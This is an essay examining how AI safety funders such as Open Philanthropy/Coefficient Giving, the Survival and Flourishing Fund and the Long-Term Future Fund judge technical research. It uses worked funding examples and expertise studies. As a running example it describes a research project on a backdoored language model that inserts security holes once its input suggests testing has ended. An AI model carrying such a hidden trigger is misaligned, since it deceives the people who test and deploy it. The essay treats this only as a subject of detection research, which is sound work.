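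She wanted a grantmaker to be able to say which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what people would do with the results. If a critic pointed out that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted the grantmaker to have a better answer than "funders should support a range of things". Collins met a similar standard in his argument with Barish about noise at LIGO.

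Cotra set out the case against forming such views. It takes months, and little money goes out in the meantime. At the end the funder will still be uncertain and will still want to diversify its grants, so it might as well rely on advisers from the start. She answered that a grantmaker who understands an idea can help the researcher find the most useful version of it, which changes the details of the grant. This is convincing for projects that are still taking shape, but less so for established groups that already know what they want to do.

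In practice she compromised. For renewals and for applicants who already knew Open Philanthropy, she relied on the researcher's record and apparent commitment to reducing the risks. She saved the deeper approach for measuring the abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Her request for new tests was much narrower than Open Philanthropy's earlier requests. It described what a good test would look like and included repeated instructions to make tasks harder and more realistic. It led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion request led to another $2 million to $3 million.

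Cotra's main technical judgment has held up well. By March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest systems. But Cotra accepted that a sceptic could still object to how long she spent on each grant, since with less effort on each she might have given away twice as much across ten subjects. Nobody can check whether that approach would have done more good.

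Her experience also shows why one expert on the staff is not enough. Karnofsky, her manager, who used to argue with her about the substance of her work, left around the time she took over. The remaining leaders knew less about AI. She wrote a long memo arguing for her approach and hoped they would challenge it, but they let her go ahead despite their doubts. Much like a funder with an outside adviser, they could choose whether to trust her but had difficulty checking her reasoning. She also struggled to hire people for a method she had not fully worked out. In September 2024 she took a four-month break and did not return to the role.

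### The 2025 request

Peter Favaloro had by then begun building a second team to work alongside Cotra's. He agreed with critics that a shortage of grantmakers had limited Open Philanthropy's technical grants, and said the shortage had arisen partly because technical people were hard to hire. But he also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Open Philanthropy may have been partly responsible for this, since researchers have little reason to prepare a proposal when nobody is asking for one.

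The new team issued its call for proposals in early 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Individual grants would mostly be between $50,000 and $5 million. The staff replaced the four directions of 2021 with 21 research areas, which they chose after consulting technical advisers. Many involved trying to make language models break their own rules, studying how models might deceive people, or examining the models' internal workings.

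Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would be especially demanding about three others: new kinds of AI model whose reasoning would be easier to follow, conceptual work on risks from AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people.

The list leaned towards "areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and Open Philanthropy said it was not a ranking of the most important research. This was sensible, since inviting proposals that a funder cannot judge wastes its time and the applicants'. But it means that which specialists the funder hires can affect which research it pays for. Two of the three areas with a high bar are also ones in which an experiment is least likely to show who is right. Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason for its caution, and may have expected fewer strong proposals there.

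Open Philanthropy made applying easy. The first stage was a 300-word expression of interest, and people could send as many as they liked. It encouraged them to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. A busy professor could write 300 words in an evening, so strong applicants had less reason to drop out than in the 2015 competition.

### How an application would proceed

The machine learning team that competed with a mathematician for a single grant wants to test ways of catching a deceptive language model. It might train a model to write secure software until its input suggests that testing has ended, and then to insert security holes. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only in response to a trigger, is called a backdoor.

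The team starts with the guide to the research areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), which lists backdoors among its favourites. Eligible proposals had to study backdoors planted by someone with full access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The backdoors also had to be hard to detect or remove, for example because they survive ordinary safety training. Open Philanthropy preferred models that do something harmful and competent over ones that produce rubbish, and triggers that depend on a change in the situation over ones that depend on a particular phrase. The team's idea meets both preferences.

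The team then sends its 300 words and should hear back within two weeks. Any careful reader can check the proposal against most of the eligibility rules, but judging whether the project is new takes more knowledge. The guide cites experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, and later experiments in which researchers detected or removed them. An evaluator has to know whether the team's proposed detector differs from the methods used in the later experiments.

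Max Nadeau, one of the grantmakers, told applicants about common reasons applications failed. Some applicants had not read the eligibility criteria. Others did not explain how their project differed from earlier work, or did not seem to understand that work. Others showed no experience of running machine learning projects, and he advised people without it to work with someone who had it. An evaluator can check experience from a CV, but needs interactional expertise to tell whether an applicant understands the literature.

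If the idea passes, Open Philanthropy asks for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of how the team will organise the work. For a small grant, a short video call is probably the only other step. A larger grant involves more discussion of whatever worries the evaluator most. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

The hardest question about this project is whether researchers can learn much about deception that arises by itself from catching deception that people planted on purpose. Open Philanthropy compared backdoored models to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. A sceptic could reply that training a model to deceive may leave traces that natural deception would not. No eligibility rule settles this, so the evaluator has to weigh the argument, as Cotra wanted grantmakers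 to be able to do.

Finally, someone else approves the grant, and the lawyers complete their checks before any money is paid. Open Philanthropy changed its approval process for this request so that the team could work faster, but it did not publish the details, name the people who read applications, or say when they would ask an outside expert. In a separate request, its governance team told applicants that outside advisers might see their proposals and that waiting for them could delay a reply. The technical request gave advisers only one published role, helping to choose the areas, though staff may well have asked them about particular applications too.

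The mathematician would have had a much harder time winning a grant. The closest match would have been the area for entirely new approaches, which had a high bar and required applicants to explain how their agenda would prevent or reduce scheming by AI systems. The project also had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The mathematician could still have succeeded, but Open Philanthropy had largely chosen between the two projects when it wrote the request.

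### From answering applications to designing projects

Technical grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025) had earlier, in November 2025, put the 2024 total at $40 million and expected more than $130 million for 2025. The 2025 money was spread over more than 200 grants, so the average grant was less than $800,000. One of the smaller grants, which the University of Waterloo announced in December 2025, gave two professors $412,500 over two years to work on safer AI agents.

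Alexander Berger, the chief executive, credited much of this growth to the 2025 request. He did not give a separate total for the request or say how many applicants succeeded, so outsiders cannot easily tell how selective the process was.

Berger also argued for spending faster. Better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, he wrote, so the field was now short of money and people rather than useful lines of research. If he is right, a funder can reasonably investigate each grant less deeply and make more of them, but if researchers are still asking the wrong questions, more money will mostly fund more work on those questions. Berger's claim is a technical judgment about the whole field, and he presumably relied on his AI staff for it, since he had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and US policy.

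In March 2026 Berger warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, but by May Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants with Good Ventures' money, including governance and other AI work as well as technical research. A new AI grantmaker could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, more than the entire technical programme gave in 2022. Coefficient Giving said it could not hire enough suitable people to spend the money well, though some outsiders doubted that the job needed such scarce specialists.

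Coefficient Giving was also changing what its grantmakers did. They would look for something the field lacked, work out what kind of project could supply it, and recruit a founder, rather than mainly answering applications. Possible projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and better technology for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out as they work. This approach takes far more staff time for each dollar granted, so Coefficient Giving had to make trade-offs.

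Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance on 25 January 2026, explaining that staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The technical request had stopped taking ordinary applications in April 2025 because it had reached its deadline. The 2026 hiring round was also mainly for teams other than the technical one. The roles Effective Altruism listed were in governance, biosecurity, training and recruitment for the field, and special projects in case transformative AI arrives soon. Berger expected teams to differ in how they balanced old grantees against new ones, so the governance team's choice is weak evidence of what the technical team did.

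Designing projects takes different skills from judging applications. A grantmaker judging an application looks for faults in someone else's idea. If the idea is the grantmaker's own, the founder is best placed to find its faults, but may be reluctant to criticise a plan that pays their salary. The grantmaker also has to set the technical direction and find people to carry it out, as Barish did at LIGO, though Barish then spent years working alongside those people every day.

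Berger saw some of this danger. He warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He also argued that creating new organisations is worth the early effort because of what they can do later. His best-known success in AI safety is MATS, which trains researchers in the field. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the programme that became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. (Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff.) But MATS began as a side project by some students, so its success supports backing other people's ideas early more than it supports designing projects inside the funder.

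### What the technical grantmakers had done before

Short biographies are available for eight people who have worked on the technical team. Coefficient Giving publishes those of Peter Favaloro, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Max Nadeau, Matt MacDermott, Aidan Ewart and Erin Robertson. METR publishes Ajeya Cotra's, and MATS publishes Ben Bateman's.

| Person | Role on the technical team | Earlier work and training |
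|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Led the programme in 2024 | Degree in electrical engineering and computer science; research on AI forecasts and risks at Open Philanthropy |
| Peter Favaloro | Program director | Economics and public policy; research at the hedge fund Bridgewater; comparing causes at Open Philanthropy |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | Program director | Doctorate in economics; research posts at Oxford; comparing causes in global health |
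| Max Nadeau | Associate program officer | Computer science degree; interpretability research; training programmes for AI safety researchers |
| Matt MacDermott | Associate program officer | Doctorate in computer science; research scientist at LawZero, an AI safety non-profit |
| Erin Robertson | Associate program officer | Maths and philosophy; founded an AI safety charity and ran its research programme |
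| Aidan Ewart | Senior program associate | Research fellowship at Anthropic; undergraduate study |
| Ben Bateman | Chief of staff | Six years at GiveWell; director of operations at a biosecurity fund |

In a recent job advertisement for technical grantmakers, Coefficient Giving said it expected to rely on their "inside views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas". An inside view is a judgment that someone reaches by working through the subject rather than by deferring to experts or to past success rates. Candidates had to be able to assess whether a proposal was feasible and new, and to be "at home in technical conversations with researchers", which is very nearly the definition of interactional expertise. According to a copy on the job site Remote Rocketship, published safety research was useful, particularly for senior roles, but not a firm requirement.

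The governance team hires differently. In May 2026 its head said that generalist grantmakers often do well straight out of university, and gave four of his own hires as examples. One, Nick Gabrieli, had a degree in philosophy and mathematics and had done student research on steering language models and on AI regulation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Nick Gabrieli*. Much of the skill in governance may lie in combining what different specialists know, as Alex Lawsen, who makes governance grants, argued in a post that Coefficient Giving recommended in its newsletter. A lawyer, a diplomat and a computer engineer may each know something relevant to a treaty on AI chips, but none of them can judge all of it. The remark about graduates is therefore a poor guide to the skills needed to assess an experiment on backdoors.

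### Which kind of expertise they have

None of the eight technical grantmakers is a clear case of someone referring expertise from machine learning to alignment, as Barish referred his from particle physics to gravitational waves. Those with research experience in AI had mostly been working on safety already, so they did not have to apply their knowledge to a new field. An engineer who had spent ten years improving search engines before becoming a grantmaker would be a better example.

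Nadeau, MacDermott and Ewart are better described as having contributory expertise in parts of the field they fund. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had to look outside its staff for people who could do the research. But the three's expertise covers only some of the 21 areas. Someone who has studied the inside of neural networks may never have designed a test of whether people can keep a deceptive AI under control. In most areas even a former researcher has to rely on interactional expertise, with some help from general experience of machine learning. Anyone who has trained models knows, for example, that a new method can look good merely because the researchers put less effort into tuning the old one. This knowledge is technical referred expertise, though it comes from closely related work.

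Cotra and Robertson probably learned more from long contact with researchers. Cotra spent years discussing AI risk with people across the field, and Robertson ran a programme in which others did the research. Robertson's experience also resembles what Collins and Evans had in mind when they wrote about managers, since she had watched many research projects succeed or fail before she had to choose among proposals.

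The two program directors best support a third explanation, that grantmakers have no technical source field and bring general methods for setting priorities. Both trained in economics and then compared very different ways of doing good. People who do this work learn to ask how much a project would achieve, how likely it is to succeed, and what would happen without the grant. These are good questions to ask about a backdoor experiment, but the answers depend on technical facts that the method does not supply. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also knows from experience what research involves, as Barish and Sanders did, but economics is much further from machine learning than one branch of physics is from another.

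Biographies are a limited test, because they mostly show what people knew when they arrived. Barish's would have made him look poorly prepared for LIGO. Favaloro was already working on technical grants before the 2025 request and may have learned a lot.

The team therefore looks somewhat like LIGO, with leaders from elsewhere and specialists beneath them. By Collins and Evans's rule, the people fluent in both technical languages should be the ones who combine the two kinds of knowledge, and at Coefficient Giving those people are mostly the more junior grantmakers. They have a good deal of influence because they investigate the grants, but someone more senior usually has to agree. It matters a lot whether that person can follow the technical argument or can only judge how confidently the grantmaker makes it.

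Staff turnover makes this harder. Three technical grantmakers left in 2021, and Cotra left the organisation in 2025. Berger wrote that some of the people he wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. When a grantmaker leaves, the organisation loses what they learned from years of conversations with researchers, and their successor has to renew grants without having worked out the original reasons for them. Written explanations would help, but they take months to produce, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers now have much more money to give away in that time.

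## Panels, part-time judges and regrantors: other ways to decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a panel of judges for each round instead of employing specialist staff, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides how much to trust each judge. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on a small committee of people who mostly had other jobs in AI safety. The FTX Future Fund and Manifund gave individuals, including alignment researchers, budgets to spend at their own discretion. All of these funders use experts they don't employ full time, but they differ in who finally decides whether a piece of research is good.

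### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its judges recommenders and its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders state how much good each further dollar to an applicant would do, rather than voting for or against the applicant. The figure usually falls as the grant grows, because the first $100,000 may pay a researcher's salary while the fifth $100,000 pays for something the group could do without. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures as the round goes on.

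Tallinn similarly estimates how much good would come from letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then calculates the resulting grants. He can test different levels of trust in the recommenders before committing any money and adjust the results at the end. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he can also make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse.

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and three applicants: the mathematician, the machine learning team that wants to test ways of catching backdoored models, and a group that wants to run a training course for new researchers. Two recommenders, Ada and Ben, score each further dollar like this:

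| Applicant | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 8 up to $120,000, then 4 | 0 |
| Backdoor tests | 6 up to $100,000, then 1 | 9 up to $100,000, then 1 |
| Training course | 2 | 7 up to $100,000, then 3 |

Both of them like the backdoor tests, so the software needs a rule for sharing the cost. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, launched the platform Lightcone Commons in July 2026, which uses the same basic method. Under the rule in his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, judges split the shared cost in proportion to their budgets, and anyone who wants the grant to be larger pays the rest alone.

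If the donor gives Ada and Ben $150,000 each, Ada spends $120,000 on the theorems and the remaining $30,000 on the tests. Ben matches her $30,000 and adds another $40,000, which brings the tests to $100,000. Beyond that he prefers the course, so he spends his last $80,000 on it.

Now suppose the donor finds Ada's reasoning better and gives her $225,000 and Ben $75,000. They split the cost of the tests three to one, so Ada pays $75,000 and Ben $25,000. After funding the theorems and the tests, Ada has $30,000 left, which she spends on more theorems. Ben spends his other $50,000 on the course.

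The donor could also defer to the average of Ada's and Ben's scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with part of its money, through an artificial judge it calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The averages are 7.5 for the tests, 4.5 for the course and 4 for the theorems, so the tests and the course each get their first $100,000 and the theorems get what is left.

| Whom the donor trusts | Theorems | Backdoor tests | Training course |
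|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben equally | $120,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Ada three times as much as Ben | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Only their average | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Ben thinks the theorems are worthless, but they receive at least $100,000 in every case. The process is meant to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and objections from the others do not block a grant. In 2025 it led to a recommendation of $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice.

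This also makes the process fairly tolerant of ignorance. Ben may have given the theorems a zero because he found a flaw in them or because he didn't understand them, and the software treats both zeros the same way. If the donor trusts Ada and Ben separately, the mathematician loses only a chance at Ben's share, but if the donor relies on their average, Ben's zero also reduces the effect of Ada's informed score. A project that only a few people can judge therefore does better under the S-process than under a system that averages everyone's scores, if one of those people is on the panel.

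Recommenders can also game the process. Suppose Ben controls $75,000 and pretends not to care about the backdoor tests. Ada then pays the full $100,000 for them and has only $5,000 left for more theorems, while Ben spends all his money on the course. By hiding his opinion, he has moved $25,000 from the theorems to the course, and the tests are still fully funded. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Chen, Habryka gave this as one reason for the donor to decide last. A donor who reads the recommenders' reasoning closely may notice the trick and reduce Ben's share.

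### Who sat on the panel and what they could assess

Recommendations through the S-process grew from about $2 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $34.33 million in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results. The fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025. Nearly $10 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the applicant raises money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by subject and classified 86 per cent of the money as going to AI.

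Six of the twelve recommenders that year served on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track for work against concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track for work that helps disadvantaged people benefit from AI. All of them could still recommend money for any eligible applicant. The nine who agreed to be named had very different backgrounds. Nate Soares had done mathematical alignment research at MIRI, Nathan Labenz hosts a podcast about AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about it.

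The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, though the fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track, with twice as many people, directed $14.97 million, and the Fairness Track only $1.8 million. The fund does not explain the difference. Tallinn's trust in each recommender must have affected the totals, but the recommenders' own figures must have too, since a recommender who sees little worth funding will direct less money.

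MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, all but $46,000 of it from the Freedom Track. The research non-profit FAR AI received a recommendation of $919,000, with $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and only $10,000 from the Freedom Track. So MIRI seems to have had one or more strong supporters on a single track, while FAR AI had broader and milder support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $54,000 for MIRI a year earlier. The two Freedom Track recommenders who gave their names, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both years, so new judges are probably not the main reason for the thirtyfold increase. The track directed about four times as much money in 2025, and MIRI's own needs may have changed. Most of MIRI's 2025 money was also a matching pledge, which is less certain support. An applicant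 who saw only the totals could still easily think that the fund had changed its mind about MIRI's work.

Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both helped run MIRI, sat on the Main Track in 2025. When Mowshowitz first served, in 2021, the panel voted on each declared conflict of interest. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join the discussion or fund it. Exclusion mattered less than it would on a committee that votes on grants, because any other recommender could still fund the organisation alone. The rule stops recommenders from paying themselves, but they can still favour research that starts from their own assumptions.

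The fund deliberately chose Mowshowitz as an outsider because it wanted a variety of perspectives. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he declared deep disagreements with the effective altruism movement and worried that it was becoming an "insider-biased system". Someone like him can notice when several applicants rely on the same fashionable assumption, but is less well placed to judge whether a theorem is new.

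Zvi also had to judge how worthwhile each donation would be according to Tallinn's charitable goals, as he described in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. In Collins and colleagues' terms, Tallinn sets the priorities and the recommender estimates what would serve them. This divides the two judgments more cleanly than most funders do, but the recommender's scores combine them again. A low score does not show whether the recommender doubted the research or thought Tallinn would not care about the result.

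Mowshowitz did not see many great opportunities in the field in his first round, in 2021, but he saw plenty in his second, in 2024. The field had grown in those three years, so there may really have been more of them. He had also spent much of that time writing about AI, and people may find more to admire in a field as they get to know it better.

Time limits what recommenders can assess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them to skim every application that has cleared its first hurdle, but not to evaluate each one fully. Habryka expects a new judge on his own platform to need at least 40 to 50 hours. Fifty hours spread evenly over 100 applications would be half an hour each, which is enough to look at the applicants' past work, see whether the budget makes sense and ask someone who knows them, but not to check a proof. In 2016 Open Philanthropy needed 12 readers and a full-day meeting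 to review five pieces of work from MIRI, and its reviewers still disagreed.

Habryka told Chen that making everyone look at everything was "insane" and that recommenders should stick to subjects they understand, as they can on Lightcone Commons. This should improve the technical judgments, and a judge who reads only ten applications can spend five hours on each instead of half an hour. But one or two people may then decide the funding for a whole subject, and nobody else on the panel will have read enough to question them. Habryka has interests on both sides of this argument, because he now runs a rival platform and the 2025 round recommended $1.3 million for his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure.

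His platform advises donors who do not already trust any of the judges to set aside about 10 hours to read their evaluations and watch their debates, and donors who want to choose projects directly to plan on about 50. Donors who choose a judge may never need to understand the research. If they learned to judge people in business or science, they are using something like referred discrimination. But their evidence is how well each judge writes and argues. Judges receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so a judge trusted with $1 million earns $20,000 whether or not the grants turn out well.

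### Part-time managers at the Long-Term Future Fund

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the people who judged the applications also made the decision together. In April 2019 the fund described its procedure as a mixture of independent voting and discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In later years, one manager usually investigated an application, several managers scored it from −5 to 5, and the average score largely decided the outcome.

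Suppose the fund pays for any project with an average score of at least 2.5. Three managers who each give a project a 3 will fund it. If one gives it a 5 and the other two, who cannot follow the research, give it 0, the average is only 1.7 and the project fails. Under the S-process, the enthusiast would pay for it from their own share. The committee's discussion gave such projects some protection, since a manager who knew the subject could explain it to the others before they settled on their scores.

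Several managers did know the subject, including, in 2021, the alignment researchers Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger. The chair, Asya Bergal, also worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, so she helped decide for both the largest funder in the field and one of the small funders that applicants might have hoped would give them a second opinion.

Most applicants asked for small sums, often for a few months of one person's research, and there was little past work to judge, so the managers asked around. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund explained one grant partly by noting that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him", and another by the good impression the applicant had made on an academic it trusted. In both cases the fund relied on insiders' ability to tell good researchers in their field from weak ones. This takes little effort and is often a sensible way to choose between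 unknown researchers, as long as the applicant has met people the managers trust.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The managers rejected some applications at a glance and accepted half of the rest, so they must have properly considered roughly 650 in 16 months, or about 40 a month. The median applicant waited 29 days for a reply, while an S-process round takes six to eight months.

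Because the fund moved quickly, its reports on its decisions fell far behind. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues admitted in *July 2021* that their account of 18 grants was "substantially delayed", and 52 later grantees asked the fund not to publish anything about them. The published explanations also make the fund look more confident than it may have been. The Long-Term Future Fund explained in 2019 that the manager most excited about a grant generally wrote it up, so readers get the best case for the grant and seldom learn what the sceptical managers thought.

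Managers have been open about some of their mistakes and near misses. In 2023 Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, described several unnamed applicants who had looked promising until the managers learned why other funders had turned them down. The reasons were often private, such as bad conduct or poor work that outsiders had not seen. Small funds face this problem continually because good projects can often get money from a larger funder, so projects that come to a small fund later are more likely to have been refused by someone better informed. Even an excellent researcher will not discover such reasons by reading the proposal more carefully.

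### Giving researchers their own budgets

A regrantor can make grants without having to persuade a committee. In 2022, FTX's foundation, the Future Fund, gave more than 100 people budgets to pass on as grants. FTX collapsed before most of the projects showed results, so the field's largest trial of regranting provides little evidence about whether it works. Manifund, which Austin Chen co-founded, began a smaller programme in 2023. Its regrantors have included Hubinger and Gleave, the two researchers who earlier served on the Long-Term Future Fund's committee.

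This replaces referred expertise with contributory expertise. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, led a 2024 study in which backdoors survived ordinary safety training. He would know from his own work whether the machine learning team's backdoor detector was new and which ways of training the model would make the test too easy. An evaluator at Open Philanthropy without that experience would have had to learn this from published papers or from someone like him. Regrantors can also fund a project while colleagues are still only discussing it, long before a stranger could assess it.

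But the detector project assumes that planted deception is a good guide to deception that arises naturally, and Hubinger's own study depends on the same assumption. He may well be right, and he has thought about the objection far longer than most critics. He is also among the people least likely to conclude that this kind of research is a dead end. His expertise helps him judge the details well, but it makes him less independent in judging whether the whole approach is worth funding. Studies of grant reviewers have looked for the same bias in other sciences.

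Contributory expertise is also narrow. Hubinger once worked at MIRI, so he could probably follow the mathematician's proposal too, but few people who run experiments on language models could. Most regrantors would be outsiders for one of the two projects and would have no fellow committee member to correct them.

Regrantors tend to fund people they already know, because funders choose them for their personal knowledge. They can therefore miss good researchers they don't know. Having many regrantors can reduce this problem, but only if the funder chooses people with different friends and theories. As another safeguard, Manifund publishes grants with the regrantor's reasons so that other researchers can object in public.

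The Survival and Flourishing Fund tests its regrantors, called Speculators, by comparing their choices with its panel's. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators, who can approve grants from their own budgets at any time of year. If the panel later recommends money for the same organisation, that money first repays the Speculator's budget. A Speculator who gives a group $10,000 gets all of it back to spend again if the panel recommends at least $10,000. Speculators whose choices the panel doesn't recommend eventually run out of money.

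In 2025, Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of the money that the panel went on to recommend, and only $0.59 million more than it thought right. All of that excess went to seven organisations that received a recommendation, including the Center for AI Safety, which received $145,000 of it. The figure does not seem to include money for groups that the panel turned down altogether, so the real rate of disagreement was probably higher. The test also rewards Speculators for predicting the panel, so one who funds excellent research that the recommenders do not understand will lose money on it.

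Speculators have more power than their budgets suggest, because one person's early decision usually determines whether the panel seriously considers a project. More than 95 per cent of the applications that past panels evaluated had first received a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can add an application without one but rarely do. The fund's organisers also have power. According to Habryka, they stopped all Speculation Grants to advocacy groups in 2026, which held up money that about 25 organisations had been told to expect.

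Even a grantmaker who focuses on one topic receives proposals they cannot judge. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes one person's attempt to fund work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. More than 100 people applied, asking for between $1,000 and $300,000, and about three-quarters of the applications did not look promising. The grantmaker sorts applications into obvious rejections, obviously very promising projects, unexciting ones, and those that might be either very promising or a trick, and thinks only the last group deserves much time. If still confused after a proper look, the grantmaker does not fund the project but may mention it to people with better taste.

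This rule is honest and keeps a specialist from funding impressive nonsense. But the most original research in a small field will often look confusing at first, and the rule sends it to other people who may be equally confused. The blog Astral Codex Ten had the same trouble with a much wider range of projects. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 grants from 654 applications and explains that some good ideas went unfunded because nobody could study them in enough depth.

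### Whether quick panels make permanent staff unnecessary

In May 2026 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team appealed publicly for more grantmakers, writing that each unfilled post usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled. He pointed out that people without years of AI safety experience serve on the fund's panels, study the applicants for a month or two, and direct millions of dollars on the common-sense grounds that a group seems good and needs money. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use.

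Alexander presented this as a dilemma. If such quick judgments are good enough, Coefficient Giving could make them too and would not be short of staff. If they are not, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

The head of the governance team gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget. It might want money from other funders so as not to depend on Coefficient Giving. Its next project might be worthwhile but less valuable than other uses of the money. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving could not check again every few months. Or it might still be waiting for review. He did not know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees. He knew something specific that made him doubt some grantees, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have chosen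 differently.

He also said that his team would spend much of its new staff time planning new projects and recruiting founders for them, whereas recommenders mostly respond to applications.

The reply deals with the second half of the dilemma. Quick judgments can be much better than nothing even if they are worse than slow ones, and a panel can rely on slower work that others have done. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five organisations Alexander named, most of them within the past year. A recommender who gives METR money after Coefficient Giving has investigated it is partly relying on that investigation. Panels would probably do worse if nobody else in the field did these slower investigations.

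Larger grants also need more scrutiny. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. Alexander suggested $50 million for five groups, which is more than the fund recommended for all 89 of its recipients. Common sense may be enough to see that METR could use another half a million dollars, but someone has to examine the plan to judge whether it could grow by $10 million without losing its best people to management.

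The reply is less convincing about the other half of the dilemma. Two of its reasons, the long wait between reviews and the queue, restate the staff shortage that Alexander was asking about. A temporary panel seems well suited to those cases, because the organisations are well known and have already passed at least one careful review, and the choice is mostly about how much more to give them. Open Philanthropy once used a committee for much the same purpose, with members' votes setting the size of MIRI's later grants. The risk, as happened there, is that grants grow while the technical review gets older. A panel could still handle top-ups for a year or two at a time if permanent staff remained responsible for checking the research itself.

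Private information is a better argument for permanent staff, and Zhang's cases support it. But staff who know of a serious problem could warn a panel without revealing the details. A reader of the exchange suggested something similar, that Coefficient Giving should tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of its reasons applied to each applicant. That would cost far less than hiring another grantmaker, but applicants would find it hard to answer a warning without details, and one funder's mistake could spread to all the others.

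Habryka goes further than Alexander. He told Chen that he does not believe in professional grantmaking at all, because people who do it full time stop having the experiences that would help them judge. He has a point, since a researcher who joins Coefficient Giving slowly loses touch with what it is like to run experiments, while a part-time judge goes back to the laboratory after the round. But a recommender who serves only once will probably never find out which of their grants failed, as someone who stays for years can.

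Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, seems willing to use both methods. When Lightcone Commons launched two months after the exchange, Habryka named him as one of the biggest funders of its first round.

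## How well people judge research outside their own field

The dispute over quick panels depends on how well people can judge kinds of research they have never done. Individual grants are poor evidence of this because nobody can see what else the money would have achieved. Researchers have tested such judgments more directly in physics, medicine and energy, and in 2026 in AI safety, but they tested scientists and reviewers rather than AI safety grantmakers.

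### Collins among the physicists

For about ten years from the mid-1990s, the sociologist Collins spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists. He couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector, but he thought he could make reasonable technical judgments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes two tests of that belief.

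In the earlier test, a gravitational-wave physicist asked another physicist in the field and Collins the same seven technical questions. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not decide which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions, such as how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity. Nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored all 72 answers in random order, from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

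| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Neighbouring physicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Two physicists from another university | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |

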